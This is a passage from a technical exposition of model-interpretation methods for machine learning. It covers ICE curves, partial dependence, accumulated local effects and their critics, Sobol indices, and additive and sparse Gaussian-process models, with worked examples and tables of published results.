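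The same paper gives a less favorable example, a network with three hidden units that predicted the quality of about 5,000 white wines. On average, predicted quality rose with pH. For many low-alcohol wines, it fell and then rose, but the data included no low-alcohol wines at the pH values where it rose. The paper suggests that the network probably extended the upward trend from stronger wines to these.

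Averaging hides such parts of the curves but does not remove them. In the earlier example of two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.95, partial dependence at $x_1 = 2$ averages predictions over all observed values of $x_2$. Only about 9% of these values fall in the range that contains 95% of real cases with $x_1 = 2$. Even at $x_1 = 0$, the corresponding figure is only 46%.

Checking inputs in pairs can miss an implausible combination. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* describes a penguin whose altered bill depth is plausible for its weight and for its species, but not for a bird of that weight and species. ICE curves are safest for inputs that vary independently of the others, such as a randomly assigned treatment in a trial.

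Methods that use ICE curves to find regions can inherit the fault. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* argues that this matters less if the curves are used only to detect interactions, since real interactions still make them disagree. That is a reason to expect these methods to miss few interactions, but they may still detect false ones, because a forest's predictions where there is no data can make the curves differ even if the true effects are additive.

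### How accurate the curves are

To speak of an error in a partial dependence curve, one needs a correct curve to compare it with. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define it by applying the same formula to the true function instead of the fitted one. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, then divide the expected squared error at each value of $x_j$ into three parts:

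$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance from refitting the model} + \frac1n \times \text{variance of the ICE curves}.$$

The last part arises because the average uses only $n$ points. After centring, it depends only on interactions that involve $x_j$, because without them all the centred curves are identical. It is usually the smallest source of variation. In a simulation with independent inputs and well-tuned boosted trees, refitting on new data accounted for 96% of the variance for an input with interactions. An error band that treats the model as fixed would omit this refitting variance.

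Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend refitting. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, describe the procedure. The analyst trains the model $k$ times on resampled data, computes a curve each time, and averages the curves. If $v$ is the variance between them at some value of $x_j$, the band there is

$$\text{average} \pm t\sqrt{\Big(\frac1k + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)v},$$

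where $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The second fraction is a rough correction for the overlap between the resampled training sets. With 15 refits and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, it makes the band 2.2 times as wide. In their simulations, bands without it generally covered their target much too rarely. Filling in each missing value only once also made the bands too narrow.

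Bayesian models offer a shortcut, since they already represent many possible functions. For a committee of networks like MacKay's, the analyst can compute the partial dependence of each member and look at the spread. For a Gaussian process, the variance of the averaged curve is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{l=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}\big[f(x_j,c_i),\, f(x_j,c_l)\big],$$

with the covariances taken after training. Averaging the ordinary error bars would generally make the band too wide, because errors at different points partly cancel.

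None of these bands reliably includes bias. The target in Golchian and Wright's coverage tests was the average curve that the learning method would produce, which may differ from the true one. Heiß and colleagues show how large the difference can be with the function

$$f = x_1 + \tfrac12x_2^2 + x_1x_2,$$

where the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The true partial dependence of $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1. They fitted two well-tuned models to 1,250 points. For a model made of smooth one-input terms and pairwise interactions, the typical error of the centred curve was 0.07. For boosted trees it was 0.53, which is large for a curve whose own standard deviation over the data is 1. With 10,000 points, the trees still had a bias of about 0.42. Extrapolation is the likely reason, since the smooth model has the same form as the true function and can continue it into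 the empty corners, while the trees can't.

Heiß and colleagues also tested whether to average over the training data or over data held back from training. Held-back data are preferable in theory, but using the training data added no noticeable bias to their partial dependence curves, and the larger sample reduced the variance. Averaging curves from cross-validation worked best for models that overfit. They tested only two kinds of model and a few inputs, so the results may not hold for large networks.

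ICE curves can differ in shape because of a real interaction or because the model has fitted noise. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test to distinguish the two. They fit a model in which the input of interest acts additively, create 19 artificial data sets from it by reshuffling its errors, and train the original type of model on each. They then mix the real ICE plot in with the 19 artificial ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify. For the wines, it was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots, so there is only modest evidence that the effect of pH on quality depends on the other inputs.

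## Accumulated local effects for correlated inputs

A partial dependence curve for the current temperature in MacKay's hot-water model would, at its hot end, combine a hot hour with the recent weather of every hour in the data, including the coldest weeks. Averaging only over hours that were about that hot keeps the calculation where there are data, because their recent weather was mostly warm too, but the resulting curve mixes the effects of current temperature and past weather. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this mixing by averaging small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves.

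### Averaging over similar cases

The repaired curve is the marginal plot,

$$M_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_j, C) \mid X_j = x_j\big],$$

where $C$ stands for the other inputs of a random case whose input $j$ has the value $x_j$. To estimate it, the analyst takes the data points whose real value is close to $x_j$ and averages their predictions. Partial dependence averages over all the data points instead.

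Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, and both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among cases with $x_1 = 2$, the average of $x_2$ is 1.8, so the average prediction is 3.8. The marginal plot for $x_1$ is a line with slope 1.9, although raising $x_1$ by one unit with $x_2$ fixed raises the prediction by 1. If $f$ were just $x_2$, the marginal plot for $x_1$ would still have a slope of 0.9. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) compares this to omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out an input correlated with one it includes.

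We can use the marginal plot to make a prediction for a case when we know only its $x_1$, but not to determine what $x_1$ contributes.

### From small changes to a curve

Apley and Zhu propose ALE as a way to separate the two. The procedure is:

1. Divide the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals with boundaries $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, so that every interval contains about the same number of data points.
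2. Take each data point in an interval and evaluate $f$ twice, with $x_j$ moved to the upper end of the interval and then to the lower end. Leave the point's other inputs alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains $x_j$.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

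Before the last step, the curve is

$$\hat g_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x_j)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i\,:\,x_{ij} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \big[f(z_k, c_i) - f(z_{k-1}, c_i)\big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of data points in interval $k$, and $k(x_j)$ is the interval that contains $x_j$. For a smooth $f$ and ever narrower intervals, this approaches

$$\int_{z_0}^{x_j} \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z, C) \,\Big|\, X_j = z\Big]\,dz.$$

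For $x_1 + x_2$, both evaluations of a data point contain the same $x_2$, which cancels in the subtraction. The difference is the width of the interval, so the curve has a slope of 1. The same cancellation occurs for every additive function, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Partial dependence also gives the right curve for an additive $f$, but with correlated inputs it has to evaluate $f$ far from the data, where a fitted function may no longer be additive.

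ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs $2n$ evaluations of $f$ per input, whatever the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs $K \times n$ on a grid of $K$ values. For all 14 inputs of a network, with 100 data points and a grid of 20 values, ALE needs 2,800 evaluations and partial dependence needs 28,000. With $K = 100$ and about 17,400 data points, Apley and Zhu computed an ALE curve on a laptop in under a second and a partial dependence curve in about five seconds. For a plot of two inputs together, ALE still took under a second, while partial dependence took about eight minutes.

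Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, uses the speed of ALE to approximate partial dependence. She shuffles the values of $x_j$ among the data points, which removes their correlation with the other inputs, and then computes ALE. The shuffled points include the same implausible combinations of inputs as partial dependence, so this method also extrapolates.

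### The product of two correlated inputs

The methods give different answers for $f = x_1x_2$ when the inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The average of $x_2$ at $x_1 = z$ is $\rho z$, so the marginal plot is $\rho x_1^2$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the average slope at $x_1 = z$ is also $\rho z$. Accumulating these average slopes from 0 to $x_1$ gives an accumulated local effect of $\rho x_1^2/2$.

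| Method | Curve for $x_1$ | At $x_1 = 2$, if $\rho = 0.9$ | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice at the means | 0 | 0 | the prediction for a case with $x_1 = 2$ and an average $x_2$ |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | the average prediction if every case had $x_1 = 2$ and kept its own $x_2$ |
| Marginal plot | $\rho x_1^2$ | 3.6 | the average prediction among cases that really have $x_1 = 2$ |
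| ALE, before centring | $\rho x_1^2/2$ | 1.8 | the sum of small steps in $x_1$ from 0 to 2, each averaged over the cases found there |

Centring lowers the ALE curve by $\rho/2$, so the plotted height at $x_1 = 2$ is 1.35.

The marginal curve rises twice as much as the ALE curve because $x_2$ tends to rise with $x_1$. Half of the 3.6 comes from the steps in $x_1$ and half from the accompanying steps in $x_2$. Partial dependence is zero because it gives equal weight to cases with positive and negative $x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$, however, nearly every real case has a positive $x_2$, and in those cases the prediction rises with $x_1$.

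No one-variable curve reveals that $f$ is a product. The parabola could equally come from an additive function that contains $0.45x_1^2$. Apley and Zhu therefore consider it "largely academic" whether zero or the parabola is the better curve, and recommend also plotting the ALE interaction of the two inputs, which is

$$x_1x_2 - \tfrac12\rho\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

In this example, the whole ALE curve for $x_1$ comes from an interaction. This also contradicts the claim in the manual of the R package "ale", *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (2026), that interactions do not affect ALE values.

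### Apley and Zhu's experiments

Apley and Zhu tested ALE on artificial data for which they knew the correct curves. They placed 200 points along the diagonal $x_2 = x_1$ and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate, which gives a correlation of about 0.97. The output was $x_1 + x_2^2$. They fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, roughly the size with the lowest cross-validation error.

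The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was much too high around $x_1 = 0.2$, because it included predictions from the corner with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$, which had no data and where the tree greatly overestimated the output. The marginal plots for the two inputs nearly coincided, since each contained the effects of both inputs.

They then added noise to the output and trained a neural network with ten hidden units on each of 50 new data sets. In cross-validation the networks explained 96.5 to 97.5% of the variance, and the theoretical limit was about 97.2%. All the ALE curves were close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. So a network can predict almost as well as possible where there are data and still have misleading partial dependence curves. Both tests used an additive function,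 though, so they don't show how well ALE works when inputs interact.

In a third experiment, Apley and Zhu used hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, with eleven inputs including temperature and "feeling temperature", which also accounts for humidity and wind. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rose up to about 26 °C and then fell, while partial dependence for the same network kept rising, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in extreme heat. Their argument is weaker evidence than the artificial tests, because it concerns the overall effect of hot weather, while the ALE curve for feeling temperature leaves out whatever the network attributes to the actual temperature.

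The same data show why plotting two inputs together can be useful. The ALE interaction between the hour and the weather ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide a range as that of the weather's separate effect. Bad weather reduced predicted rentals most during the rush hours. Around midnight, the interaction term alone rose as the weather got worse, but with the separate effects added, worse weather lowered the prediction at every hour.

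### How many intervals

The shape of an ALE curve depends on the intervals. If they are wide, step 2 moves the data points a long way, possibly outside the data. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives an example with two inputs that are always equal and range from 0 to 10. The function is $x_1x_2$ as long as the inputs differ by less than 0.5, and it diverges rapidly beyond that. With fewer than 20 equal intervals, each is wider than 0.5, so some of the moved points land where the function diverges.

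Narrow intervals have the opposite problem, because they contain few points. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *RHALE* with Goldstein's function, where the slope for $x_2$ is 5 or −5 depending on $x_3$. They drew 100 points and used 20 intervals, so each interval has about five points. The average slope in an interval then has a standard error of about 2.2, although the true average is zero. These errors partly cancel when added up. The total change over the whole range has a standard error of about 1 with either 20 intervals or one, so the number of intervals affects the bumps in the curve more than its overall rise.

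DALE, an estimator proposed in 2022, replaces the differences in step 2 with the derivative of $f$ at each data point, multiplied by the width of the interval. It never moves a point, and the analyst can try other intervals without evaluating $f$ again. For a neural network, software can compute the derivatives for all inputs in one pass per data point, which Gkolemis and colleagues count as equivalent to one evaluation. With 14 inputs and 100 points, DALE needs 100 passes instead of 2,800 evaluations. But the method is useless for decision trees because they fit step functions.

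RHALE keeps these derivatives and chooses the intervals automatically. Within an interval, the slopes at the data points can vary because cases with the same $x_j$ respond differently, or because the average curve bends. Moving the boundaries changes only the variation due to bending, so the algorithm chooses the boundaries that minimise the total. It requires a minimum number of points in each interval, typically 5% of the data, and slightly favours wide intervals. In a test with 60 points, the true curve was half of a sine wave followed by a flat stretch. The algorithm used six intervals for the wave and one for the flat part. Five equal intervals blurred the wave, and fifty gave a very noisy curve.

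The original version with intervals and differences is still in use. One example is *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for rule-based prediction.

### What the curve leaves out

Over a wide range of an input, an ALE curve need not describe any single case. For $x_1x_2$, each case's ICE curve is a straight line because $x_2$ is fixed, yet the ALE curve is a parabola. As $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2, the prediction rises by 3.6 for a case with $x_2 = 1.8$ and stays the same for a case with $x_2 = 0$. The ALE curve rises by 1.8 over this range, combining local changes in the prediction from different cases at different values of $x_1$.

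Apley and Zhu also warn that it is wrong to read the curve as what happens when one input moves through its entire range and the others stay fixed. Even if $f$ is additive, such a move would leave the region covered by the data. They regard the steps as the real result and the accumulated curve as a convenient way to see them together. They justify adding up the steps on the grounds that this gives the correct curve when $f$ is additive.

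Opposite effects can cancel in an ALE curve, as they do in partial dependence, so the ALE curve for $x_2$ in Goldstein's function is flat. RHALE shows the cancellation by adding a band for the spread of the slopes, which here runs from $-5x_2$ to $5x_2$. But for $x_3$ the band has zero width, and Gkolemis and colleagues wrongly conclude that $x_3$ is not related to the output. When $x_3$ crosses zero, the output changes by $10x_2$, which can be anything from −10 to 10. The derivative with respect to $x_3$ is zero on both sides of this jump, so a method that uses only derivatives at the data points can't detect it. The differences in Apley and Zhu's version would average about zero, but their spread would reveal the jump.

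Zhang and Apley acknowledge that neither ALE nor the other one- and two-variable plots clearly show interactions with the omitted inputs when there are many of them.

ALE has another limit when two inputs are almost perfectly correlated. It shows how the model divides the effect between them, but the data may provide no evidence for that division. In another example from Gkolemis and colleagues, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $f = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The ALE curve for $x_1$ falls with slope −1 until $x_1 = 0.5$ and is then flat. The marginal plot falls twice as fast, and partial dependence is the curve $(1-x_1)^2/2$. They call the ALE curve correct, and it is a reasonable answer for this $f$. But a model that had learned $\max(0, 1 - 2x_1)$ instead would make identical predictions for every real case. Its ALE curve for $x_1$ would fall with slope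 −2 until $x_1 = 0.5$, and its curve for $x_2$ would be flat.

### Grömping's objection

Opinions of ALE differ sharply. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* describes it as a "faster and unbiased alternative" to partial dependence, while Grömping calls it "defective". Her main example is

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $x_2$ a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The partial dependence of $x_2$ is a line with slope 0.5, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, the slope of the ALE curve falls from 0.86 at $x_2 = 40$ to 0.14 at $x_2 = 60$. With a correlation of 0.9, it rises from 0.14 to 0.86.

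Grömping argues that this bend is part of the interaction and doesn't belong in a plot of a single input. Apley and Zhu had already defended such curves, arguing that it is unclear whether separate effects mean anything when correlated inputs interact strongly. Grömping answers that one could defend the marginal plot with the same argument.

That comparison goes too far, because the marginal plot is wrong even for $x_1 + x_2$, while ALE departs from the separate effect only if there is an interaction. ALE's slopes are also accurate averages. With the negative correlation, cases with $x_2 = 60$ have an average $x_1$ of 6.4, so their average slope is −0.5 + 0.64, or 0.14. But Grömping is right that when there is an interaction, the shape of the curve depends on the correlations in the data as well as on $f$, so anyone who reads the bend as a property of $f$ alone will be misled.

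Her tests with random forests are less favourable to partial dependence. She trained two forests on 2,000 points with an input correlation of −0.9, and both explained 95.3% of the variance. But their typical errors over an even grid of input combinations were 11.6 and 18.3, while the noise in the data was 2. For the less accurate forest, partial dependence was almost flat. The ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range but fell slightly towards the ends. Grömping still recommends partial dependence, together with ICE curves and dots for the actual predictions, so that viewers can see where the curves extend beyond the data.

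### Separate curves for similar cases

Grömping also suggests dividing the data into groups by an input that is strongly correlated with $x_j$, averaging the ICE curves within each group, and drawing each average only over the values of $x_j that occur in that group. In a model of the fuel economy of 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90. Predicted miles per gallon fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful fifth of the cars and hardly at all among the most powerful.

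Grouping the data doesn't correct a poor model's errors. When Grömping divided the data for her less accurate forest into quarters by $x_1$, the curve for $x_2$ fell slightly in the lowest quarter, although the true slope there averages about +0.25.

Conditional-subgroup methods search for suitable groups automatically. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes the best-known version, by Molnar and others, which divides the data into groups whose members have similar input distributions. To measure an input's importance, it shuffles that input's values within each group and records how much the model's error grows. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), one can also compute a separate partial dependence curve for each of these groups. REPID instead looks for groups with similarly shaped ICE curves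 and may leave the inputs strongly correlated within a group.

For the function $x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs, dividing the cases into quarters by $x_2$ gives four straight lines for $x_1$, with slopes of −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. These lines show the interaction much more clearly than the single parabola does. Grouping reduces the extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it, because the inputs are still correlated within each quarter, at 0.37 in the middle two and 0.71 in the outer two.

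Importance scores from such groups need careful reading, because two strongly correlated inputs can both score low when each contains most of the other's information. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) points out that the groups also have to be large enough. Dividing the 100 welds in Bhadeshia and colleagues' training set into quarters by one input would put 25 welds in each group, but dividing them into quarters by each of two inputs would leave only about six per group.

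## Models built to be read one variable at a time

Slice plots, ICE curves, partial dependence and accumulated local effects all describe an already trained model. An analyst can instead restrict the model before training it, so that $f$ is a sum of a few curves and surfaces. Plotting these terms then shows all of $f$. But $f$ can be divided into terms in many ways, and the meaning of a single curve depends on which division the model uses.

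### Dividing a function into terms

The functional ANOVA decomposition writes $f$ as

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots n}(x).$$

This equation alone does not determine the terms. We can add 5 to $f_1$ and subtract 5 from $f_2$. We can also move a whole curve from $f_1$ into $f_{12}$, because a function of $x_1$ alone is also a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both changes alter the plots without changing the predictions.

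For independent inputs, zero-mean conditions remove this freedom. Let $u$ be the set of inputs in a term, and $p_i$ the probability density of input $i$. Each term has to average zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others:

$$\int f_u(x_u)\,p_i(x_i)\,dx_i = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } u.$$

To see that this settles the terms, average both sides of the decomposition over all the inputs. Everything except the constant vanishes, so $f_0$ is the mean of $f$. Next, average over every input except $x_j$. Any term that contains another input vanishes, which leaves

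$$f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j] - f_0.$$

Averaging over all inputs except two gives the two-variable surfaces in the same way, and leaving out more inputs gives the higher-order terms. When the inputs are independent, $f_j$ is the centred partial dependence curve. A model built from such terms therefore contains its own partial dependence plots, as well as the interactions that those plots leave out.

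Another option is to require each term to be zero whenever one of its inputs is zero. The curve for $x_j$ is then a slice plot anchored at zero, minus the prediction at the anchor point. The choice makes a large difference. For $x_1x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the zero-mean conditions give

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big) + \big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big),$$

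which has two rising lines and a surface. Anchoring at zero gives no lines at all, only the surface $x_1x_2$.

### Sobol indices

Under the zero-mean conditions, different terms are uncorrelated. One of any two terms contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input makes their product vanish. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of $f$, so each term accounts for a definite share. Sobol indices express these shares for the inputs:

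$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\sum_{u \ni j}\mathrm{Var}(f_u).$$

The first-order index $S_j$ includes only the input's own curve. The total index $T_j$ also includes every interaction that involves the input, so it is zero only if the input has no effect.

For $x_1x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, both curves are zero and the surface is the whole function. The first-order indices are 0 and the total indices are 1. The totals add up to 2 because the interaction counts once for each input. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, each curve has variance 1/48 and the surface has variance 1/144. The first-order indices are then 3/7 and the total indices 4/7, so the curves account for 6/7 of the variance. This measure of interaction therefore depends on the inputs' ranges as well as on the formula.

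Total indices also correct the ranking by slice height. In $x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ with standard normal inputs, the slices for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are flat when the other inputs are held at their means, but each variable has a total index of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for $x_1$.

### How much accuracy additivity costs

The strictest restriction keeps only the constant and the curves. This is the generalised additive model,

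$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $g$ is a fixed function, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. On the scale of $g$ the model is additive, so the curves describe it completely.

Statisticians traditionally built the curves from splines, which are smooth functions pieced together from polynomials. Boosted versions use decision trees that each use a single input. *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models* (Wang, 2025) describes several neural versions. Neural additive models train a separate network for each input, while neural basis models learn a small set of curves and blend them in different proportions for each input. These designs may produce better curves, but they still leave out interactions, so some models add surfaces for pairs of inputs.

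*Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) measured how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions. It compared Gaussian processes on five regression data sets, and the test mean squared errors for four of them appear below.

| Data set | Linear model | Curves only | Fully flexible | All orders, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.404 | 0.149 | 0.157 | 0.089 |
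| Robot arm | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| Servo | 0.523 | 0.281 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| Housing | 0.289 | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.102 |

On the concrete data, the curves alone predict slightly better than the fully flexible model. On the other three data sets, they have roughly twice its error. Because the loss of accuracy from additivity varies this much, the analyst has to measure it for each data set.

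*Accuracy Versus Interpretability in Flexible Modeling* (Plate, 1999) turns this measurement into a method. Plate fits a series of Gaussian processes, starting with a completely flexible one and making them more and more additive. For each one, he records the test error and how far the model is from additive. If the error hardly changes, the interactions matter little and the analyst can use the additive model. If it rises sharply, the additive model's curves would leave out important interactions. Plate also plots each input's overall effect and shows which inputs interact and how strongly.

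According to Duvenaud and colleagues, Plate's model has only one-variable terms and a single term in all the inputs. Its covariance function then has the form

$$k(x,x') = a\sum_j k_j(x_j,x_j') + b\prod_j k_j(x_j,x_j'),$$

where each $k_j$ is a covariance function for one input. Lowering $b$ relative to $a$ makes $f$ more additive. The drawback is that even a simple interaction between two inputs has to go into the term that contains all of them.

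Duvenaud and colleagues include every order in between and give each its own weight:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{d=1}^{n} \sigma_d^2 \sum_{j_1<\dots<j_d} k_{j_1}k_{j_2}\cdots k_{j_d}.$$

With ten inputs there are 1,023 products, but a recursive formula computes their sum in a number of steps that grows only with $n^2$. Training sets the weights $\sigma_d^2$ to the values that make the observed data most probable. As the last column of the table shows, this model was much better than the fully flexible one for concrete and about as good for the robot arm.

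Additive terms also change how a Gaussian process extrapolates. The usual covariance function treats two points as related only if they are close in every input. A one-variable term relates them if they share the value of a single input. Duvenaud and colleagues demonstrated this with a sum of two sine functions and training data from a small L-shaped region. The additive model correctly predicted a peak far from the data. But this worked because the true function is additive, and the training data contain little evidence about the function in the empty corner of the L.

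### Kandola's sparse models

A model with a thousand terms is no easier to read than a neural network. Kandola therefore starts from all the terms and removes most of them. In this method, called SUPANOVA, every term has its own weight $c_u$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x), \qquad K(x,x') = \sum_u c_u \prod_{j \in u} k(x_j, x_j'), \qquad c_u \ge 0.$$

Training minimises

$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha^\top K\alpha + \lambda_c \sum_u c_u.$$

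The second part penalises functions that aren't smooth. The third penalises the sum of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. The calculation has three stages:

1. Set every weight to 1 and fit the coefficients $\alpha$.
2. Hold $\alpha$ fixed and choose the weights.
3. Refit $\alpha$ with the terms that remain.

The next table gives the average test error over repeated random splits of the data. The first row is for the artificial problem in which only five of the ten inputs affect the output.

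| Data | Terms kept | Sparse model | All terms | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 7 of 1,024 | 2.22 | 4.84 | 6.53 |
| Car mileage | 8 of 64 | 7.08 | 6.97 | 11.4 |

On the artificial problem, removing terms more than halves the error. On the car data, it makes little difference to accuracy but leaves far fewer plots to look at.

The mileage plots are broadly as expected, with predicted miles per gallon falling as weight and horsepower rise. The curve for model year is flat until 1973 and then rises sharply, which Kandola suggests was due to the oil crisis. However, model year also appears in a surface with acceleration and in a three-input term with acceleration and horsepower, so this curve shows only part of the year's effect.

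It isn't an average effect either. Kandola's terms use the spline covariance function

$$k(v,w) = vw + \tfrac12\,vw\min(v,w) - \tfrac16\min(v,w)^3,$$

with what appears to be a misprint in the thesis corrected. This is zero whenever $v$ or $w$ is zero, so every term is zero when one of its inputs is. The curve for the year is therefore a slice plot in which the other inputs are at the zero of their scales, apparently the bottom of their ranges. A car with the lowest weight, the lowest horsepower and the lowest acceleration figure all at once is probably even less realistic than a car that is average in every respect.

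### Main effects hidden in interactions

One-variable curves can omit an input that the model uses, as Kandola's model of aluminium plate shows. This sparse model keeps 12 terms besides the constant. Silicon, magnesium, stretching and the duration of the heat treatment each have a curve, but thickness doesn't have one in any of the ten random splits of the data. This is surprising, because the linear model of Kandola and colleagues gave thickness a large negative weight. In the sparse model, thickness appears in surfaces with magnesium and with the reduction ratio, and in a three-input term with copper and silicon. All three terms occur in every split.

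The model of Boston house prices has the opposite problem. Its plots show four curves and ten surfaces. The curve for the number of rooms needs an axis that goes up to 60, although the highest price in the data is 50 (thousand dollars). The surface for rooms and access to highways falls towards −50. Large terms with opposite signs partly cancel, so neither plot gives a realistic idea of what an extra room is worth.

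A simpler example is the interaction in the artificial problem, $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$, where the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kandola notes that the model should not need curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$, because this function is zero when either input is zero. But under the zero-mean conditions, the two curves would account for 84% of the function's variance. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who expects the curves to show average effects would be badly misled by a model that omits them.

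The fitted models still included a curve for each input. When Kandola fitted the sine function on its own, a weak smoothness penalty produced only the surface, while a strong one produced the surface and two curves, because splitting the function into smaller pieces reduces the penalty. The curves are slices along the axes, where the true function is zero, so they are errors in the fit rather than a different description of the same function.

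Purification moves the hidden effects back into the curves after training. For a surface $f_{12}$ and independent inputs, the analyst:

1. averages the surface over $x_2$ at each value of $x_1$, subtracts this average from the surface and adds it to the curve for $x_1$;
2. does the same with the two inputs exchanged;
3. moves the mean of each new curve into the constant.

The predictions don't change, and the terms now satisfy the zero-mean conditions. If there are three-input terms, their hidden parts have to go into the surfaces first, then into the curves. After purification, the plate model would have a curve for thickness unless the average effect of thickness were flat.

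The weights of Duvenaud and colleagues are misleading for a similar reason. They read these weights as the share of the variation that comes from each order. For the robot arm, 99.5% of the total weight went to the term in all eight inputs, which cannot be plotted. But a term in eight inputs can contain curves and surfaces of every lower order. For example, if the length scale for $x_2$ in a product $k_1k_2$ is very long, then $k_2$ is close to 1 everywhere, and the "interaction" is practically a curve in $x_1$.

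### Building the zero-mean conditions into the model

Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, avoid the need for purification by changing the one-input covariance functions. For each input they use

$$\tilde k(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{m(x)\,m(x')}{\int m(t)\,p(t)\,dt}, \qquad m(x) = \int k(x,t)\,p(t)\,dt,$$

where $p$ is the density of that input. This is the covariance of a Gaussian process that we know averages zero over $p$. For interactions they multiply these functions together, and they add a separate constant. With independent inputs, every term then satisfies the zero-mean conditions automatically. They call the result the orthogonal additive kernel.

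To show the benefit, they generated data from

$$x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$$

plus noise. They trained the older additive model from nine random starting points and got three different solutions. In these, the interaction surface had absorbed part of the parabola in $x_1$ and of the straight line in $x_2$. The orthogonal model reached the same solution from all nine starting points and recovered the correct terms.

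For the robot arm, the orthogonal model needs only three terms to explain over 99% of the variance of $f$. The curve for one joint angle accounts for 49%, the curve for a second angle for 17%, and their joint surface for 34%. The total indices of the two angles are therefore about 0.84 and 0.51. The model's test error was about the same as that of a fully flexible Gaussian process. So the eighth-order interaction in the earlier model came from the way it divided $f$, not from the robot arm.

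Lu and colleagues report a similar result for five million particle collisions with eight inputs. Ten curves and surfaces explain 96% of the model's variance. When the model scores a random collision of the kind physicists are looking for and a random other collision, it scores the first higher 86.5% of the time. Two neural networks reached 86.7% and 85.6%.

They conclude, to their surprise, that low-dimensional functions can model all of their data sets, but their detailed results are less favourable. They tested the model on 24 further regression data sets, and these six show how much the results vary. The figures are typical test errors, scaled so that the output has a standard deviation of about 1.

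| Data set | Orthogonal additive model | Ordinary Gaussian process | Linear model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.300 | 0.047 |
| bike | 0.023 | 0.353 | 0.517 | 0.020 |
| kin40k | 0.581 | 0.682 | 1.000 | 0.187 |
| protein | 0.987 | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.623 |
| airfoil | 0.837 | 0.456 | 0.721 | 0.387 |
| pol | 0.848 | 0.396 | 0.736 | 0.151 |

Averaged over all 24 data sets, the error was 0.475, compared with 0.478 for the ordinary Gaussian process, 0.455 for boosted trees and 0.445 for a neural network. This is respectable, especially since the data sets were not chosen to be additive. But a neural network had only a third of the error on kin40k, and the results in the last three rows are much worse.

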